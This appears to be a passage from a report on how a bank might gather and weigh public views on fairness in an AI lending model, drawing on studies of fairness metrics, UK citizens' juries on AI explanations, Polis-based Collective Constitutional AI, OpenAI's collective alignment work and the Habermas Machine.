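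On average, participants chose about six features. They chose gender and foreign worker status most often (21 people each), followed by age (20). But 15 people chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan. The only feature nobody chose was the amount of credit requested. When participants thought a feature had little to do with repayment, they often saw its influence on decisions as unfair, whether or not the law protects it. This fits what borrowers and drivers said about relevance in the previous section.

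Participants created 128 pairs of features and metrics. The table compares them with the first choices in the EARN study, where ties bring the total to 20.

| Metric | First choices, EARN study | Pairs, study of 26 people |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 31 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 18 |
| Consistency | 5 | 18 |
| Equalised odds | 1 | 10 |
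| Predictive equality or outcome test | 0 | 3 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 0 |
| The participant's own metric | Not offered | 28 |

Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features. Those who chose counterfactual fairness often did so because they thought a feature such as age should make no difference to the decision. For foreign worker status, the most popular metric was equalised odds, because participants wanted equal treatment among both good and bad credit risks. Most of the metrics that participants devised themselves combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

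Participants set strict thresholds. Those who matched foreign worker status with equalised odds allowed an average gap of 3.2 percentage points, and those who matched dependants with conditional statistical parity allowed 3.5. Luo and colleagues compare such figures with the conventional thresholds of 10 and 20%, but some of these comparisons aren't valid. For example, a 6% threshold for counterfactual fairness allows up to 6% of applicants to get a different decision when their age changes, which isn't a gap between groups. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds for different metrics may not be comparable.

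Small groups make strict thresholds hard to apply. Among applicants in the test data who had been in their jobs for more than four years, the model approved 14 of 15 women and 74 of 81 men, a gap of about two percentage points. If it had refused one more woman, the gap would have been nearly five points, and the model would have failed a 3.5-point threshold.

Participants could reorder their priorities after matching features with metrics, and ten did, mostly by moving one feature. They may have learned from the exercise or been unsure from the start. A bank should ask for the ranking both before and after it explains the metrics, and find out why any participants changed theirs.

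Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people but excluded four who judged fairness by whether the model used the right information about an applicant's ability to repay. They also removed some answers from three others who wanted to exclude features from the model. These exclusions were reasonable in a study of outcomes, but they left out the views of people who were thinking about procedural fairness, a concern that the next study showed to be common.

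### Forty-seven criteria from 18 people

In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) asked 18 people without AI training to write their own fairness criteria for the German credit model. Participants first said what fairness meant to them. They then saw cards explaining the eight metrics and used software, with a researcher's help, to turn their ideas into rules a computer could check. When the software couldn't handle an idea, a researcher programmed it during the session. Sessions lasted about 95 minutes.

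| Kind of criterion | Number | People who wrote one | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing outcome metric | 15 | 8 | Unskilled workers with good credit have the same chance of approval as other workers with good credit |
| Combination of existing metrics | 8 | 6 | Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity both hold for gender |
| New outcome metric | 6 | 5 | Limit the share of good applicants whom the model refuses |
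| Procedural rule | 18 | 12 | Leave gender, foreign worker status and telephone out of the model |

Only two of the 15 criteria in the first row concerned age or gender. The rest concerned features such as the applicant's job, which discrimination law doesn't usually protect.

Three of the new outcome metrics used the false negative rate:

false negatives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

In lending, this is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model refuses. The first section's invented model refuses 13 of the 130 people who would repay, or 10%. A limit on this rate protects creditworthy applicants in general but doesn't compare groups. If all 13 belonged to group B, the rate would still be 10%. But the model would be refusing more than a quarter of the people in group B who would repay.

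Ten of the 18 procedural rules banned certain features. The others described how the model should use them. One participant wanted credit history and savings to count, gender and age to have no effect, and credit history to matter most. With ω standing for the weight that the model gives a feature, this becomes

ω(credit history) ≠ 0 AND ω(savings) ≠ 0 AND ω(gender) = 0 AND ω(age) = 0 AND ω(credit history) > ω(every other feature)

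A computer can check this rule quickly, but the bank has to measure the features on comparable scales first. For example, the weight on age changes if the bank records age in months instead of years. The rule also doesn't stop the model from inferring age from other information.

Luo and colleagues scored procedural fairness as the percentage of a participant's rules that the model followed. With five rules, a model that broke only the ban on using gender would score 80%, the same as a model that broke only the least important rule, so a bank should treat a ban as pass or fail.

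All 18 rules concerned the use of features. None dealt with explaining a refusal or letting the applicant challenge it, which are also parts of procedural fairness. People were asked how to assess "the AI" and used software built around features, which probably steered them away from these subjects.

### One criterion, from plain words to a formula

A 26-year-old woman who had never taken out a loan worried that the model would repeat a historical bias against women. She would let the model receive applicants' gender, but said that "for two identical [individuals], there shouldn't be any prediction difference" based on gender.

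To make this testable, she chose gender as the feature, with women and men as the groups. Counterfactual fairness matches her sentence closely. In the first section's notation, the score is

(1/N) Σ 1{ p(X, female) = p(X, male) }

It equals 1, or 100%, if changing the recorded gender alters nobody's decision. She then added demographic parity, meaning equal rates of good credit ratings for women and men:

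P(Ŷ = 1 | female) = P(Ŷ = 1 | male)

She joined the two conditions with AND, so a model that fails either one is unfair. Ideally, she wanted no departures from the rule, but she thought this was unlikely in practice.

The second condition requires much more than her original request that two identical applicants get the same decision. Suppose group A in the invented example consists of men and group B of women, and the model doesn't use gender as an input. Changing an applicant's recorded gender doesn't change the decision, so the model meets both her original request and the first condition. But it approves 74% of men and 50% of women, so it fails the second condition by 24 points and is unfair by her formula.

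She may well have wanted both conditions, since a bias in past lending could affect women's records as well as how the model treats them. Or the cards may have given her the idea. The bank could find out by showing her that result and asking whether the model is fair. If she says yes, the bank should remove the second half of the formula.

Her criterion also complicates the finding that laypeople don't choose demographic parity. Two participants in this study included demographic parity in a total of three criteria when they could combine it with counterfactual fairness. In the child-maltreatment study, where people could approve more than one condition, demographic parity got 43% of the possible support. People may accept equal rates as one of several requirements without choosing them as their favourite definition of fairness.

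Translating participants' criteria into formulas can also introduce mistakes. Another participant's criterion concerned foreign workers with short loans. The paper describes these as loans of up to one year, but the formula includes loans of up to 24 months. This kind of error could change which applicants a bank checks, and a participant who can't read the formula might not notice it.

### Whether participants understood the metrics

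If people don't understand the metrics, their preferences among them mean little. In the EARN study, eight of the 18 participants found the software mentally demanding, and six wanted to know more about what the metrics meant in practice. One understood the calculations but said, "[I] don't know what the point is." In the study of 26 people, nine mentioned the time and effort it took to understand the metrics and terms. The software's average usability score was 61.83 out of 100, below the usual benchmark of 68.

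Luo and colleagues reply that all the participants completed the tasks, and that hearing them think aloud let the researchers verify their understanding. This is some evidence, but a person can give a fluent reason that is wrong. One participant wrongly thought that a model satisfying either consistency or counterfactual fairness would also satisfy the other. A model that ignores gender satisfies counterfactual fairness for gender, but it can still approve one applicant and refuse an almost identical one who falls just below the cut-off.

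The criteria-writing study provides better evidence. Its participants afterwards answered ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts and scored an average of 88.9 out of 100. They rated the overall workload at 7 on a scale of 0 to 21, although the average for mental demand was nearly 12. These results suggest that people without AI training can learn this material with individual help. But the study didn't test participants beforehand, so it doesn't show how much they learned, and 14 of the 18 had university degrees. The study also doesn't show that a typical applicant could learn the same things from a web page.

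Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, designed a test of how well non-experts understand a fairness metric. They explained a metric in plain language using a hiring scenario, asked questions about the definition and its implications, and counted the correct answers. They also examined how comprehension relates to people's feelings about a metric. A bank should do the same, because a metric could be popular mainly among people who misunderstand it.

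People who don't understand a fairness criterion can bluff a definition more easily than an answer about its consequences. A question about consequences might be: "A model approves 80 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Everyone it refuses would have failed to repay. Does it satisfy demographic parity? Does it satisfy equal opportunity?" The model fails demographic parity because the approval rates differ, but it satisfies equal opportunity because it approves every man and woman who would repay.

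### Facilitators, small samples and borrowed data

Participants needed help with the metrics, and helpers can influence answers. In the study of 26 people, researchers explained the procedure and the software but gave no opinions about fairness. In the criteria-writing study, researchers went further and helped turn rough ideas into rules, which participants then confirmed. Luo and colleagues told participants that the metric cards were only examples, and report that feedback from a pilot suggested the cards had not influenced the criteria. But people often can't tell what has influenced them, and 23 of the 47 criteria used or combined the metrics on the cards. A randomised comparison, in which half the participants wrote their criteria before seeing any cards, would better test whether the cards influenced them.

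The samples are also small. None of the 18 people in the EARN study made demographic parity their first choice, but even if they had been a random sample, which they weren't, this would not prove that hardly anyone prefers it. If a share p of the population does, the chance that none of the 18 would is (1 − p)¹⁸, which falls to 5% only when p reaches about 15%. The three credit studies also come from overlapping teams in Glasgow that used the same data, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies. The researchers acknowledge the small samples and call for larger and more varied ones. The studies do establish that some laypeople hold these views and can explain them.

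The data are old, with loan amounts in Deutschmarks. Luo and colleagues concede this but argue that the general patterns in people's reasoning may still be informative. Their argument is reasonable for the finding that people look beyond protected features, but the prominence of telephones is of almost no use to a modern lender.

The label for good credit has a more serious problem. According to the EARN paper, experts assigned it. A metric such as equal opportunity would then compare people whom experts rated well, not necessarily those who would repay, and any bias in the ratings would carry over into the metric. One participant in the criteria-writing study spotted this risk of bias without any training. He gave more weight to procedural rules than to matching the decisions of bank tellers, who might have been "implementing those biases in the first place".

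Some of the fairness results also relied on synthetic applicants, which the software created when a participant defined a group that had no members in the data. This kept the session moving, but a bank should tell participants when it has too few cases to judge.

Finally, no participant's loan depended on their answers. The researchers avoided telling participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to judge a system as fairer when it favours them. This reduces the influence of self-interest, but it also lets participants choose strict thresholds without facing the consequences. In the invented example, keeping the gap in approval rates within 10 percentage points without refusing more of group A would mean approving at least 64 people in group B, 14 of whom would not repay. A limit of 3.5 points would mean approving 71 people and making at least 21 bad loans. Participants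 should see these figures before choosing a limit, though some might still choose the stricter one.

### What a team can use now

The three approaches suit different purposes.

| Approach | Where it works best | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a metric from choices | Short surveys of many people | Several metrics may fit the same answers |
| Explain metrics and ask | A panel choosing between options the bank could adopt | People need time and help, and can only choose from what they see |
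| Help people write criteria | Early work to find out what the standard metrics miss | The formula may not mean what the person meant |

The bank could begin by asking about a dozen refused applicants to describe fair treatment in their own words, before they see any metrics. Staff should then sort the answers. An applicant who says "Don't use my phone number" is asking for a ban on a feature, which needs no outcome metric. "Don't turn down good borrowers because they're young" can be expressed as equal opportunity across age groups. The bank should address "Let me explain the gap in my income" in its review procedure rather than force it into a formula.

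For the outcome criteria, participants probably need to learn only the two or three metrics on which the bank's realistic options differ. They should answer a few questions about consequences and get another explanation if they struggle. They should also see how many good applicants the bank would refuse and how many bad loans it would make under each option. If a panel has to agree, its members should first record their preferences and reasons privately, as in the EARN study. The facilitator can ask what the bank should do when two of the chosen metrics conflict, so that the panel doesn't just add them together.

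Before anyone adopts a fairness criterion, the person who proposed it should see one hypothetical model that passes and one that fails, and say whether each result seems right. This takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading the formula.

Luo and colleagues have published the source code for the software from their study of 26 people, so a team can build on it. But they designed it for one-to-one sessions with a researcher, which they describe as too slow and expensive to scale up. For now, a bank can expect to need about two hours of a trained facilitator's time per participant.

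## Citizens' juries and large-scale public input

Participants in the Glasgow studies needed an hour or two with a researcher to choose a fairness metric, but some questions take longer. Suppose the bank could buy a more accurate lending model whose refusals nobody could explain. Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of explanations depends on how many mistakes the model would avoid, what people use explanations for and what the law requires. Most applicants will never have thought about any of this.

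A citizens' jury gives a small group several days to learn about a question and answer it. AI developers have mostly preferred online consultations, which involve many more people for a few minutes each.

### When discussion is worth the cost

The organisers of the two British juries described below paid 36 jurors £525 each, a total of £18,900 before the cost of facilitators, witnesses and rooms. If the bank only wants to know how many applicants object to the use of postcodes, a survey is cheaper and more precise. But Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how the public might judge different proposals.

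Discussion is most useful when people can't have everything they want. An applicant who says in a survey that she wants both an accurate model and a full explanation hasn't told the bank what to do if it can provide only one. Discussion also helps when people first react with little knowledge of the issue, because evidence may change their minds. It also suits decisions an organisation will have to defend in public, because jurors give reasons and critics can check what the jurors heard. The use of postcodes probably meets all three conditions, while the wording of a refusal letter meets none.

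Interviews with refused applicants are a good way to find out what it is like to be refused a loan, and a citizens' jury is poorly suited to this. The applicants know from experience, and an interview takes an hour of their time, while a jury takes a week.

### How a citizens' jury works

Ned Crosby of the Jefferson Center, an American non-profit organisation, devised the citizens' jury in 1971. Organisers ideally invite a large random selection of households and draw jurors by lot from those who accept. They reserve seats so that the jury resembles the population in age, sex, education and so on, because a small jury picked purely by chance could leave out whole groups. If the bank picked 18 applicants this way, there would be about a 40% chance (0.95¹⁸ ≈ 0.40) that none were recent arrivals, who make up 5% of applicants in the earlier example.

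The bank also has to decide whether the jury should represent the public or the people its model affects. A jury that mirrors the public will include few people a lender has turned down. Such a jury is defensible if other borrowers would bear some of the cost of the decision, but rejected applicants should then at least appear as witnesses.

Some witnesses explain the subject neutrally and others argue for a side. At the bank, a data scientist might describe the two models, while a risk manager argues for the accurate one and a debt adviser for the one staff can explain. An independent panel should check the evidence beforehand, because whoever picks the witnesses can steer the result even if nobody says anything false. Jurors question the witnesses and discuss the evidence in small groups, where quieter people find it easier to speak. They then vote, preferably in private, and write down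 their reasons, including those of the minority.

Jurors' reasons are more useful than their vote count because juries are small. If 12 of 18 jurors prefer one model, the usual margin of error would be about 22 percentage points either way, even if the organisers had picked the jurors at random.

### The 2019 juries on explaining AI decisions

In 2018 the UK government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, and the Alan Turing Institute to write guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Project explAIn* (2019) describes their public consultation. The two organisations thought the subject too complex for surveys or focus groups, so the ICO and a health research centre jointly commissioned two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry.

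van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, give the fullest account. The organisers advertised for jurors, mainly on a job website, and 451 people applied. From these they chose 18 for each city, matching England's population on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment as closely as they could. They also matched the jurors' prior comfort with automated decisions to the results of a national survey, so that neither jury would start out unusually friendly or hostile to AI. This was careful selection but not random selection, and people who answer a job advert and have five free days may differ from those who don't.

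On the first two days, four experts gave evidence. One covered the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, one covered the law, and two argued for opposite sides. The jurors then considered four uses of AI, choosing between three invented systems for each. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Use of AI | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
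|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

No juror wanted an explanation in every context. In the medical cases, jurors wanted the right answer quickly and thought that an explanation would change little. One group wrote of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, they cared less about accuracy, because several candidates might suit a job equally well, and more about feedback that a rejected candidate could use. In the criminal justice case, some doubted that AI could predict reoffending at all.

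The jurors didn't discuss lending, but judging by their arguments, a loan refusal seems closer to the recruitment case than to the medical ones. The applicant may be able to act on the reasons and would expect a human lender to give some.

Both juries heard the same evidence, yet they disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of 18 jurors chose the partly explained system, while the Manchester jurors split evenly between all three systems. If the ICO had held only the Coventry jury, it would have reported a clear preference that a similar group of people didn't share. A bank that plans to rely on a jury's verdict should therefore run at least two juries.

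The choice between accuracy and explanation was somewhat artificial. ICO and The Alan Turing Institute acknowledge the criticism that it is a "false dichotomy", because developers can sometimes provide both, but they used it to find out how much jurors valued explanations. The size of the gap in accuracy also matters. In 1,000 decisions, the fully explained system would make 250 mistakes and the unexplained one 50. Someone who gives up explanations to avoid 200 mistakes might keep them if the difference were only 20.

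The questions may also have led jurors to imagine themselves among the majority who get a correct decision. Some industry representatives who discussed the results asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis. The witnesses also differed between cases. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker from a stroke charity, but in the others they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from job applicants or offenders.

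It's also hard to say how much the five days changed jurors' minds, because van der Veer and colleagues report no vote on these cases from before the jurors heard the evidence. In the survey research in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants were given short definitions and a slider for trading interpretability against accuracy, and they too put accuracy first. The ICO might therefore have learned about the general preference for accuracy from a questionnaire, but it would have struggled to get the jurors' reasons that way.

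The reasons did influence the guidance. The ICO and the Turing Institute made context one of its three planned principles and proposed a list of explanation types because no single kind suits every decision. For example, someone who doesn't want to follow a model's reasoning might still want to know how its makers checked that it was safe. According to HeRC, a health data research centre, jurors and policymakers met in May 2019 to discuss the findings. A draft followed that December, and ICO (2020) summarises the comments on it. The first part of the finished guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute), sets out the types of explanation. But the organisers had not asked jurors what an explanation should contain or when people should get it, so the guidance had to draw on other work for that.

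van der Veer and colleagues also conclude that a law entitling people to an explanation in every case may go against citizens' preferences. That is a lot to rest on 36 people and an invented trade-off. A right to an explanation may matter most to the few people who receive a wrong decision, and most jurors probably didn't expect to be among them.

### Voting on one another's statements

Polis, a free online platform that governments and campaigners have used in many countries, can include thousands of people, which a jury can't. Participants read each other's short statements and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but can't reply to others. This prevents quarrels but also means that nobody has to give a reason, so Polis provides only part of what a jury does.

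The software builds a table of votes with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike sit close together, and then divides the map into clusters, which it treats as opinion groups. To find shared ground, it calculates a score called group-aware consensus (GAC) for each statement s:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

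Each term is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. Suppose 1,000 applicants take part and the software sorts them into groups of 800 and 200. If 98% of the large group and 50% of the small one agree that "The bank may use postcodes", 88% of all participants agree, but the statement's GAC is only 0.98 × 0.50 = 0.49. If 86% of each group agree that "The bank should explain every refusal", its GAC is 0.74. GAC therefore ranks the statement about explanations above the one about postcodes, even though slightly fewer participants agree with it overall, because it has strong support in both groups.

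This protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to group them together. Suppose recent arrivals make up 5% of each of two groups and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement's GAC is still 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in every group gets 0.81 if there are two groups and 0.59 if there are five, so the bank shouldn't compare scores from different consultations.

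Looking for shared ground also tends to miss the questions that most need a decision. If applicants disagree about postcodes, the statement about them will be near the bottom of the bank's list, even though the bank still has to settle the issue.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to collect rules for a chatbot. They recruited about 1,000 Americans under the heading "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (reproduced in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports the method and results.

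The 1,002 participants were broadly representative of US adults in age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. That is understandable, but it left out people whom AI may affect without their knowledge. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (Huang and colleagues give an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement submitted.)

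The researchers then cut the list to 275 by removing statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, offensive or off-topic. They also removed some they couldn't implement through training, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The software found two opinion groups. Starting with the highest GAC scores, the researchers accepted statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, its list of principles for the model. This produced a cut-off of 0.723. They chose 95 to keep training reliable and the comparison fair, so the cut-off doesn't reflect participants' views on how much agreement a rule needs.

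About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad.

To test whether this made a difference, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. In this kind of training, a model compares possible responses against a written principle, and its choices shape how it later responds. The two models scored almost the same on language understanding (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), but the public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability.

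People who compared the models found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the standard model scored 22 points higher on the Elo scale used in chess, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant, and it's not certain which model did better because the paper labels the same figures "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another.

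In a test of how closely the models' answers matched American political opinion, the public model, which was trained on the public's rules, scored two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on impartiality made the model decline more often to give opinions. People evidently didn't want a chatbot that shared their politics, so a developer can't learn how people want a model to behave just by surveying their political opinions.

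The study didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and it left the model to settle conflicts between principles. The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic reported adding one principle from the exercise, on accessibility for people with disabilities. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* describes the 79-page constitution that replaced the earlier list of principles in January 2026. Anthropic calls the new constitution "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior".

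### What OpenAI adopted and declined

In 2023, OpenAI worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on a pilot that ranked the AI risks that most concerned the American public, according to OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise two years later, in which the company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge how its models should behave. About a third lived in the US, and all could read English.

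Participants looked at five to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each and explained their rankings. They didn't read the Model Spec, the long document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, and most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

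The 80% agreement is weaker evidence for the Spec than it appears, because some of it may come from the model's earlier training rather than from the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that this training included data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise the main decisions.

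| Subject | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | Adopted clearer wording: the model may write it about any politician or party, unless it exploits the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Declined, although many participants wanted more of it, because of the risk of individual targeting on a large scale |
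| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred despite considerable support, until further work on safeguards |

OpenAI adopted a clarification of an existing rule and kept its practice on the two subjects where participants wanted something different. By the definitions in the earlier section on influence, this was a consultation. The refusals may still have been right. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and nobody asked them to consider what would happen if a political campaign sent personalized messages to a million voters, a question on which a jury could have heard evidence. OpenAI published its reasons and data, but it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

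The successor project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), puts more weight on reasons. It released about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, which came from the same group of participants. For example, when a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, one criterion is that the response should warn him of the legal risks. Participants rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). In a follow-up with 982 people, responses that scored higher on the criteria beat lower-scoring ones a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. OpenAI offers CoVal as a tool for studying disagreement and measuring how models behave, but doesn't promise to change the models to match the criteria.

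In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) have the public set objectives and experts write rules meant to achieve them, so people don't have to write rules on subjects they don't know well. In a case study on mental health, about 96% of the public agreed with the objectives. Such high agreement suggests that the difficult choices came later, when the experts wrote the rules.

### When an AI system drafts the group's statement

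Language models can also help a group write down what its members agree on. The main study is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and ran several experiments with a total of 5,734 participants.

Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a political question. An AI system drafted several possible group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and used a voting rule to pick one. Members then criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it. In 56% of comparisons, participants preferred the system's statements to those human mediators had written from the same opinions. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers found similar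 results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, but the system can work with hundreds of groups at once, which no human mediator can. The more serious worry is that it obscures minority views. Because it looks for the statement most members will endorse, it may favour vague wording, which can produce the same false agreement as it does in a workshop. Tessler and colleagues analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority. That is reassuring, but a statement can mention an objection without being changed to accommodate it.

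CoVal shows how smoothing can happen. Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human reviewers to produce a short version of the full set of criteria, with at most four compatible criteria per request. They say this version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, and others wanted no religious commentary. The short version mentions neither preference, so readers can't tell from it that participants disagreed.

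The short version also favours criteria with high average ratings, but an average can hide strong objections, as it did in the survey example of two opposed groups. A bank that uses AI to summarise applicants' views should therefore publish the full set of views alongside the summary, as OpenAI did, and let people who disagree add their own statement.

### Whether anyone can speak for a worldwide model

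Loan applicants can describe what a particular model did to them, but general-purpose models are harder to discuss because people use them for almost anything. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) argues that meaningful participation depends on a specific context, which such models lack. A thousand Americans can't foresee how a lender in Nairobi will use a chatbot. They can agree that it should be respectful, but people in different places will disagree about what respect requires. Residents of one town may spot a harm that the developer missed, but they usually have no way to make the developer fix it.

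Suresh and colleagues answer that participation should happen closer to where a model is used. They propose a layer between the general model and its individual applications, where people in one field would develop shared rules and resources. Financial services is one of their examples. Lenders, debt advisers and applicants could together decide which tests a general-purpose model must pass before any lender uses it to explain refusals. For questions about fair lending, this is the most convincing reply. But local rules can't repair the underlying model. If the model works badly in Somali, a British bank can only complain, restrict its use or find another supplier.

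Some effects of general-purpose AI are local. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, gives the example of residents considering a proposed data centre. They can take part in an ordinary planning decision without speaking for the rest of the world.

A developer could also offer several defaults that reflect different values, which OpenAI mentions as future work. This could settle disagreements about how a chatbot should talk to its users, but not disagreements about harm to other people, since a landlord could choose the version most willing to help him turn away foreign tenants.

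People can't each choose their own speed for AI development. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of US voters said AI was moving too fast. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another in which 63% of Americans supported a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Austin wants governance that is representative, transparent and accountable. The polls don't measure how much people would give up for a pause, or whether they would support one if other countries carried on.

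Several proposals from 2026 would put such questions to citizens' assemblies, which are larger versions of juries. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, aims to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In September it was designing a toolkit to help communities run their own assemblies.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang propose it because they think that companies and governments would prefer to slow down together, but that each will race if it doubts the others. Reassuring them requires both a way to check what everyone is doing and an observer all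 sides trust. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the industry should pace its development, and promised independent evaluators deep access to their systems. But evaluators whom the companies engage, using risk thresholds the companies set, can't reassure a rival government.

The pace of AI development is a good topic for an assembly because it involves a trade-off, few people know much about it and it affects everyone. But representation would be thin, since the UK would get only about eight of 1,000 seats if organisers filled them in proportion to population. A government that distrusts a rival's AI companies might also distrust assembly members who live under that rival's laws, or suspect whoever chose the witnesses. Landemore and Tang don't want the assembly to coerce anyone, so its influence would depend on whether the US and Chinese governments trusted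 it.

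## Turning conflicting views into a judgement of what is fair

After its interviews, survey and workshops, the bank has several hundred pages of conflicting views. Recent arrivals object to the use of postcodes, applicants with a past refusal want a member of staff to look at their case, and some loan officers see nothing wrong with the model. The credit risk committee has to compare these views and make a choice it can defend to those who wanted a different one.

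### Building the map

A map of fairness expectations is a table with a row for each group and a column for each practice. Each cell records whether the group accepts the practice, how strongly its members feel, their main reason, and how good the evidence is.

The bank's earlier stakeholder map supplies most of the rows, which can be checked against the list in *Stakeholder-in-the-Loop Fair Decisions* (Nakao and Yokota, 2023). That list includes a borrower's business partners, whom the bank's map left out, and separates technical staff from staff such as loan officers. A single row for "staff" would hide differences in what these two groups need. In workshops about a loan model, only the data scientists needed information on sensitive characteristics, while the loan officers wanted a way to report "questionable" features that the model shouldn't use.

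The map below reuses some of the invented survey results from earlier sections and adds others. For applicants, "strong" means most would keep their answer even if it added £60 to the cost of a £3,000 loan.

| Group | Use of postcodes | Equal approval among people who would repay | Staff review of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrivals | Reject (70% object); strong; "I can't help where I live"; good evidence, random sample of 200 | Accept; strong; a short credit record isn't a bad one; weak evidence, six interviews | Accept; mild; staff could read foreign records; weak evidence, six interviews |
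| Applicants with a past refusal | Divided (48% object); strong; neighbours' debts aren't theirs; good evidence, large survey | Not asked | Accept (76% call a reviewed refusal fair); strong; a person might spot a mistake; good evidence, randomised test |
| Applicants never refused | Mostly accept (35% object); mild; they expect cheaper loans; good evidence, large survey | Not asked | Divided (48% call it fair); mild; reviewers might favour friends; good evidence, randomised test |
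| Partners who share the rent | Not asked | Not asked | Accept; strong; a refusal can cost them the flat too; weak evidence, three interviews |
| Loan officers | Accept; mild; postcodes fit their experience; fair evidence, two workshops | Divided; strong; some expect more bad loans; fair evidence, two workshops | Reject; strong; they expect no extra time for it; fair evidence, two workshops |

The committee should treat cells marked "not asked" as work still to do, not as "no objection". It should also not add up the columns, because the rows overlap (a recent arrival may also have a past refusal) and an "accept" from six interviews doesn't carry the same weight as a 70% objection from a random sample.

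Some people hold views they wouldn't give up for any amount of money. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these protected values and points out that they are hard to combine. If one person would never allow heavy pollution and another would never restrict how people drive, both views are in effect infinitely strong, and any procedure that caps their strength distorts them. The bank should therefore record "not at any price" as a separate answer rather than as the top of a scale.

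### Facts, interests and values

The bank next needs to work out whether each disagreement is about facts, interests or values, because each kind calls for a different response.

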